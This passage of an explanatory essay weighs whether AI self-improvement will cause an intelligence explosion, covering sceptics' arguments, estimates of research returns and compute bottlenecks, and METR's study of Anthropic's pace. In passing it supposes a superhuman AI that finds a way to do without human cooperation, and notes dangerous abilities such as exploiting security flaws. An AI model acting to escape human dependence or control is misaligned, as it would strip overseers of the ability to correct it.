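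Chollet's remaining argument is about culture. No one person built modern AI, and he inferred that no one AI could build a better successor. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, but few kinds of research let an AI practise against itself as Go does. Language models are a better reply. They depend on human culture, as Chollet would expect, but they learn much of it from text.

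Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and rarely explode. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and scientific instruments help scientists build better instruments. In each case some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, and progress ends up roughly linear. Yudkowsky replied that people get around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing exponentially instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, waiting for experiments might limit them to progressing fifty times as fast, which would still be a very large acceleration.

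Progress since 2017 has weakened much of Chollet's essay. He described the AI of the time as extremely specialised, which was true then but is much less true of language models. He also wrote that mathematics was advancing not much faster than in 1920. In 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and solved another Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. His broader point about surroundings still applies to work that needs laboratories, machinery or other people's cooperation.

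The philosopher Magnus Vinding develops that point in *Reflections on Intelligence*. He separates two things that people call intelligence. One is a set of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and the other is the general power to achieve goals. Good assumes that a machine that excels at the first would also excel at the second. But making a computer takes miners, chemists, power stations, chip plants and software written by earlier programmers, so the power to make one is spread across the economy. Vinding argues that if anything is improving itself, it is this whole system, and that a better mind would replace only some of its parts.

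Vinding's argument is a strong objection to the older idea that an AI could outgrow civilisation from a basement. It has less force against a company that already owns the computers and can buy whatever else it needs. Such a company could make its software far better in a few months without changing industries such as copper mining. The argument matters more for what happens afterwards, because an AI that surpassed every human researcher would still depend on the rest of the economy for electricity and replacement chips. It would need either people's cooperation or some way to do without them.

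### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, bases his scepticism on how companies build AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects in March 2026, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He expects that as a company adds agents and computing power, more of their work will be wasted or repeated.

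Part of the friction comes from people. A researcher gains a lot from having three or four AI agents work on different parts of a problem, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. AI managers could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas, so the ten-thousandth adds little that the others haven't tried. He thinks progress will eventually depend on the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

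In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who chose their moves together. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet uses the game to show that one good mind can beat a great many slightly worse ones, but the game also suggests that a million AI researchers might be worth far less than their number implies. Yudkowsky blames the crowd's loss on the slowness of human speech, which wouldn't hold back AI systems that can exchange information directly. Direct exchange would help them share ideas, but it wouldn't make the ideas more varied.

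Davidson and Houlden already assume heavy waste, since they get only an eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour. Lambert gives no comparable number, so it is hard to tell whether the friction he describes is greater than the waste they assume or the same. For his case against an explosion to hold, the friction would need to be greater, or to grow with the workforce.

Lambert's more distinctive claim is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one model without spoiling its other abilities. He says the last 1–3% of performance takes more than 90% of the effort in the later stages of training. AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

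The PostTrainBench benchmark tests some of this by asking AI agents to improve an existing model. Lambert predicted that companies' progress on it would soon stop meaning much. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best score rose from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026. Given more computing power, the winning system also trained models that did better across the benchmark's tests than a version human developers had tuned and released. This is faster progress than "not any time soon" suggests. But the model was small, and Lambert expected agents to do well on tests with scores, like these.

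The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against Lambert's view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but he thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and solving conjectures is only part of that. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can test that by experiment. In Patel's view, the transformer design of 2017 could have come two years earlier, because researchers already had the main ideas and only needed to combine them. Persistent agents with a wide knowledge of the literature should be good at combining existing ideas.

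One reader objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, since AI systems learn to score well without becoming more useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests measures that would be hard to game, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He adds that good methods tend to work on other problems too. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and it also worked for images.

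Patel also responds to the worry that progress depends on data that only human experts can provide. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, both of which an automated researcher could plausibly do.

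These replies weaken the claim that research is too messy to automate, but they don't settle whether agents can choose the right measures for themselves. People decided which experiments to run with the transformer and recognised how widely it applied. One of Patel's main examples of a good measure is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but Lambert had already pointed out that models can improve on this measure without becoming more valuable to users.

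In *Where I stand on RSI*, written in September, Lambert (2026) keeps his earlier view but is less certain of it. He expects AI to make designing and testing experiments ten times faster in the near future, but doubts that it will do the same for understanding the results and thinking of new hypotheses. If each takes up half of the research process, a tenfold speedup in the first makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. He also suspects that companies will have to devote a smaller share of their computing power to research as investors begin to demand profits. He would take a less stable kind of self-improvement more seriously if an AI came up with a fundamental breakthrough on its own.

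### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will take decades to unfold. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. In their view, each has its own speed limits, and a breakthrough in methods does little to remove the limits on the other two.

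Electric motors were available for decades before they made factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and train their workers. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make organisations cautious, particularly where mistakes can kill.

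The economic evidence so far fits this account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing quickly but that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. They describe the effects on jobs and productivity as small, and think a recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

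The economist Jason Furman (2026) reached a similar view in November in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures reflect spending on AI and shareholders' wealth, so they would be much the same if the models were useless. Productivity is the better test, and Furman describes the signs of a gain there as "debatable and not large".

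None of this rules out an explosion inside an AI company. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how quickly models improve from how quickly the economy changes in response, and the economy could keep changing slowly even if models improved very quickly. AI companies have the fewest obstacles to using their own products. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. When a reader who uses AI every day at work told him that it was transforming nothing there, Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but his argument only requires it to be good at AI research.

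Narayanan and Kapoor could make a stronger reply, that slow adoption could hold back capability too. Self-driving cars became reliable partly by driving, with each version collecting the experience that made the next one safe enough to use more widely. If an AI has to learn law or management in the same way, it can't become superhuman at them until firms let it practise. Takeoff would then be uneven, with AI far more capable in mathematics and programming than in anything that depends on practical experience. That would give little protection against an AI whose dangerous abilities were in software, such as finding and exploiting security flaws.

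Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts that the whole economy will change within a year or two. Recent progress has done little to weaken this objection, since models have improved far more than productivity figures have. But those figures are nearly worthless as evidence about the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look ordinary until very late in an explosion, so he and the sceptics would have predicted the same figures so far.

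### What scepticism can still claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sets out what he calls responsible AI scepticism, a position he leans towards. Sceptics of this kind accept that AI is improving rapidly and that nothing in the human mind is beyond machines in principle. But because predictions of unprecedented change are usually wrong, they require strong evidence before accepting one. Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument. At most, he thinks, the arguments show that self-improvement will be slower than its believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and the effects on society more gradual, not that AI is developing in a different direction.

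That is a much smaller claim than Thorstad's 2022 statement that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". It also makes the practical difference between the two sides harder to see. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Lambert quotes with approval, does not expect superintelligence within eight years, but thinks progress will be so rapid that it will feel as though the people who predicted superintelligence were right. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on an explosion.

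A debate that Patel hosted in late November gives some idea of how much informed people disagree. According to the summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 forecast, sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, doesn't expect full automation until around 2040, but he still gives the explosion about a 20% chance in the same period of little more than two years.

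## Do research gains outrun diminishing returns?

A software intelligence explosion requires that, once AI does the research, each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality (r > 1). Most central estimates of r for AI are at or somewhat above 1. But they come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, and nobody knows how much of the progress would have happened without that growth.

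### Harder ideas in other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress across a range of industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while each researcher achieved much less than before. Its best-known example, which Thorstad cites, is the 18-fold rise in research effort needed to keep chip density doubling every two years.

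Sceptics often cite this result against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't put r below 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an 18-fold rise in effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought roughly five doublings of density, which makes r about 5. Chips never set off an explosion because a denser chip doesn't supply more chip designers. If it had, an r of 5 would have meant very rapid acceleration. (The figure for labour alone would be lower, since the effort in this calculation includes spending on equipment.)

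The chip example does show that a research staff of fixed size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI find the same pattern, so any acceleration has to come from a growing workforce. An automated workforce could grow very quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, the cost of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many automated researchers after between eight months and two years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. However, part of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware, which can't be relied on in a software explosion.

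### Estimates for AI

The most cited estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used historical data from three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, the first two of which include values below 1.

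These intervals allow for both slowing and accelerating progress. Suppose that ideas get harder to find at the average rate in Ho and Whitfill's data (β = 1.01) and that AI does all the research. At the lowest value, 0.38, each doubling of software takes about 54% longer than the one before, and progress soon fades. At the highest, 3.21, each doubling takes about a fifth as long as the one before.

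All three central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for an explosion. Earlier in 2025, Eth and Davidson also judged that software progress had probably outpaced the growth in research effort. But these findings aren't independent, because they all compare software progress with the number of human researchers and so share the same weaknesses.

The most serious weakness, mentioned in "The case from automated AI research", is that computing power and research staff grew together, so progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

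To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose labour and computing power grow at the same rate and each makes a fixed proportional contribution. The average r from the three subfields is about 1.39, so r for labour alone would exceed 1 only if labour's share of the contribution exceeded 72%. Economists often use an input's share of spending as a guide to its contribution, because a company that spends well puts its money where it does the most good. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share were one-third, even the highest central estimate of r, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6.

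This is a strong reason to distrust the headline figures, but it depends on the shares being fixed. If AI researchers could manage with fewer experiments, labour would count for much more.

Some software improvements also work well only on large models. The transformer, for instance, gives large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. To show what this could mean, they use a deliberately extreme formula:

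capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

If training compute stays at 100, improving algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. In that case, an explosion driven by software alone would soon stall.

However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has pursued such methods with anything like the effort of a leading company, so there is little historical evidence of how well this would work.

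Other errors could make r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining and better software for using tools. The count of researchers is crude and could bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted people who published papers in each subfield, which can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work drives progress, or include people whose work doesn't. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked the underlying model against growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not hold at the rates an explosion would involve.

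In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied this question by looking at spending. According to Smith's summary, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The case for an explosion already allows for this, as it does for Thorstad's version of the point.

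### Can researchers replace experiments?

Testing an idea in AI research usually means running an experiment, which takes computing power. If a million AI researchers had to share the experiments that a few thousand people now run, most of them might have nothing useful to do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power.

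Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a larger workforce can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. When σ is below 1, the workforce and the supply of chips have to grow together. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, described in "The case for fast but continuous change", used the same kind of formula with ρ set to −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of two-thirds.

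The value of σ changes what an explosion requires:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the contribution has to be above 1, as in the rough calculation above.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves.

The requirement is much stricter when σ is below 1 because the fixed supply of experiments then caps useful research effort, however many AIs a company runs. Progress can speed up until research effort nears that cap. Beyond that, it can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case a fixed staff of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

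To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded as computing got cheaper. A company that can easily swap people for chips should do so when the price of chips falls relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and fitted this equation:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

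The estimated σ was 2.58, which means that when computing became half as expensive relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. If this estimate is right, labour is a good substitute for computing power, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they changed one assumption. As models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. So they divided each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, which gives the number of experiments it could run near the size of its best models. If a company's research compute and training compute both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Better algorithms don't raise that number either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for full-size training runs in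 the same proportion.

Measured this way, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Each version has a serious problem. If the simpler one were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it reversed it. The version with frontier experiments needs yearly figures for research compute, and Whitfill and Wu found none. Instead, they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

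Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a drift in the ratio would. The data can't separate the two explanations, because there are 27 observations from four companies and training runs grew throughout while computing got cheaper.

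Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that labour matters: AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but progress would slow even if σ were close to zero, because there would be nobody to design most of the experiments. The thought experiment is therefore little evidence of what ten times as many researchers would achieve.

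The strength of the compute bottleneck depends most on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. They can already do this for some purposes, such as forecasting how a model's average error will fall as training compute rises. If automated researchers improved these methods, more research effort could be put to use with the same compute. But a technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and a developer may not find out without paying for the large training run. The present evidence doesn't justify much confidence that the bottleneck will hold or that it can be overcome.

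### How strong is the loop today?

Estimates of r concern what would happen after AI took over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They divide it into links and measure each one as an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities:

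return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs. Because the links are multiplied together, one weak link can hold back the whole loop.

The return to research plays the same role as r, but its inputs include computing power as well as labour. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which makes the return 1.

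They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Tripling the compute that goes into training a model adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. To complete the loop, those 7 points have to make research effort triple again. This requires each point to add about 15% to research productivity:

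1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Here 1 is the return to research and 6.5 is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. A point is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. So on this calculation, acceleration would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The response of research effort to capability is the hardest link to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence. They made a rough estimate instead. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that comes to:

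ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% a point

The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to sustain itself. It falls short even though Cunningham and colleagues chose a fourfold figure that they knew was very likely too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and a gain in labour brings a smaller gain in research because research also depends on experiments.

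But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gains were probably larger towards the end. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be about 9%, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

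The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. The table shows the threshold recalculated for the range of cited estimates, with research inputs still growing threefold a year and everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Stage of training it covers | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
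| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the estimated 9% is already above the threshold. That row pairs the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity figure that is probably inflated, so it is unlikely to be right. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, the published estimates differ enough to change the answer. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and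 rapid acceleration.

We also can't infer from a weak loop today how strong it would be after full automation. If AI did all the research, doubling software quality doubled the effective workforce, and experiments weren't a bottleneck, the last two elasticities would multiply to 1, and the loop's strength would depend only on the return to research. At the value Cunningham and colleagues chose for that return, progress would be exactly at the threshold between accelerating and slowing down.

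### Narrow gains and growth spurts

A self-sustaining loop could still leave much of the world unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities enter the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. AI could therefore improve much faster at optimising training code, and at other work with easily checked answers such as mathematics, than at running a business. The gap might close later if a narrow system discovered something general, such as a way for models to learn quickly from a few examples.

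The acceleration could also be short. If training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the other soon limits any further gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows when the easy gains run out.

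A spurt and the start of an explosion would look much the same, so an explosion would be hard to recognise early. Knowing which kinds of algorithm AI is improving most would help. Gains confined to code that is easy to test would suggest a spurt, while gains in the basic design of models would be harder to dismiss as one.

Better models attract revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This funding can strengthen the software loop from outside, as it does in Davidson's compute-centric model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to work more slowly than the software loop, but it adds to that loop, so AI progress could accelerate even if software alone were not enough. The funding feedback is already happening inside AI companies, whatever effect AI is having on the wider economy.

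### Naam's gloomier estimate

Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no explosion soon. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation above. Yet his chart of the loop's strength cites the model that Cunningham and colleagues built.

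A single input can account for much of the gap. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that each point of capability adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over 16 points, researchers become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times. In METR's survey, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which points to a similar conclusion. With the survey's figures, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

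The two calculations also serve different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues used a figure that was probably too high and found that the loop still fell short, so their 0.56 is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Naam was trying to estimate the loop's actual strength. He relies heavily on OpenAI's data about its own research, which, as Smith summarises his argument, show AI automating only short pieces of the process. If Anthropic's engineers are overstating their gains as much as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, Naam's figure could well be closer to the truth for the first half of 2026.

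They disagree more fundamentally about how much each increase in AI capability speeds up research. Naam argues that research has diminishing returns, so each increase should help less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each increase is probably growing, and the evidence so far supports them. Early models gave researchers almost no help, and surveys and usage figures from inside the companies show a steep rise since then, although the exact numbers are unreliable. Diminishing returns could still set in later, once AI has taken over most of what it can do.

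A shortfall of 5 to 10 times is also less reassuring than it sounds. The loop's strength is the product of three elasticities, so raising each by 70% would make it almost five times stronger. If its strength doubled every year, the shortfall would disappear in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next. One of his arguments in September was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November study of Anthropic (see "Is AI research already speeding up?") calls that into question.

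### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Even if r is above 1, other shortages could slow the loop. Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from which of its own attempts succeed. AI research should suit this method fairly well, since an agent can change some training code and see whether the result improves. Biology suits it much less, because checking an idea may take months in a laboratory. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to limit an explosion to certain fields than to prevent it.

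Tasks that AI can't do might be a bigger obstacle. In METR's tests, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. They compare this to picking the low apples from a tree, where agents quickly collect everything within reach and searching for longer adds little. Interconnects had similarly predicted that more agents would produce more repetition.

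This is better evidence than most, because it measures what additional AI labour achieves on a real research problem. But the agents' results come from a single run on one small model, and a more capable agent might find improvements that these agents couldn't. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, at least when AI is improving hardware as well as software. Nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation longest or how much they would slow the rest.

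Long training runs lengthen what Ord calls the generation time, though developers can avoid some of them by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Of the three obstacles, this one seems least likely to prevent a fast takeoff, because a few large improvements in a year could be enough.

### Measurements that would settle it

Companies already hold much of the missing information, and Cunningham and colleagues list what these companies could publish without revealing much. The most useful items are how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public data exist on how much they spend running AI systems for research. Estimating algorithmic progress also requires figures on the compute used for models released since 2024,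 ideally for models of several sizes, to show whether the gains depend on scale.

Randomised trials would help more than better historical records, because labour and computing power have grown together for so long that their effects are hard to separate. A company could randomly assign some research teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would directly test whether labour can replace experiments. It would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones.

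An even easier test would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected to go twice as fast with both but only 5% faster with twice the researchers alone, experiments would be the bottleneck. If extra researchers brought most of the gain, the compute objection would be much weaker. The managers would be guessing, but they make decisions about staff and computing power every day.

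The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much research output rises with model capability, which needs a separate trial. A company could give one group of researchers its newest model and another group the previous version, then compare how much useful work each completed. Dividing the difference in output by the gap in capability would give a figure to compare with the 15% threshold. Companies would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, since a result from early 2026 may already be badly out of date.

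AI companies might not do any of this voluntarily. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on these quantities, because existing rules either miss the use of AI inside the companies that build it or don't specify what to measure. Without such reports, public estimates will keep depending on staff surveys, old training data and whatever figures the companies choose to release.

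## Is AI research already speeding up?

AI now writes most of the code at some leading laboratories, but that doesn't measure how fast AI research is moving. People often conflate four things: how much code AI writes, how much more its users get done, how quickly new models improve, and whether faster progress leads to further acceleration. A company could have AI write all its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. It could also double its pace of research once and then stay at that pace for years.

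There is strong evidence that AI speeds up coding, but only weak evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The best evidence on how quickly models improve comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### Code and productivity

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality.

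Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). In a simple model that illustrates the argument, coding and the rest of the job each make a fixed proportional contribution to research. If coding's share is a third, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If its share is a quarter, output rises by a factor of about 1.7.

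Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. AI code that works may still not be good enough to keep. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. This problem affects Anthropic's figure less because it covers only code that the company accepted. But when code takes less effort to write, people also write more code that wouldn't have been worth an engineer's time before.

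Engineers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys. METR found it hard to repeat the experiment a year later because many developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half of their tasks. It has since tried other methods, including a study of 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code, which aimed to estimate an upper limit on the speedup.

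Anthropic has relied on surveys of its staff. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026 the median researcher claimed a twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average claim for its successor, Mythos Preview, was fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed the February survey in May and thought it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

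*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a fourfold gain by a trade. Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6 times.

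Even a real gain in productivity speeds up AI progress by less, because progress also depends on computing power. Todd estimates that a gain of 1.6 times would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, and reports Anthropic's own estimate that a fourfold gain would less than double it. Both are consistent with a rule in which the pace rises with productivity to the power 0.4:

1.6^0.4 ≈ 1.2

4^0.4 ≈ 1.7

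On this evidence, Todd thought in the spring that AI was helping researchers noticeably but not enough to explain how good Mythos Preview was.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

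The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's scores for its earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR estimated "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

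METR then guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders had been unable to rule this out. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Mythos Preview, had suggested that the model might simply be unusually large, in which case the pace would soon fall back. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so its 80% estimate applies to the present and not to the whole year.

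The table shows how much AI would be contributing under different estimates of the pace. Because speed-ups multiply, 80% of a speed-up of x counts as x^0.8.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | AI's part, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across METR's analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest across METR's analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.3 |

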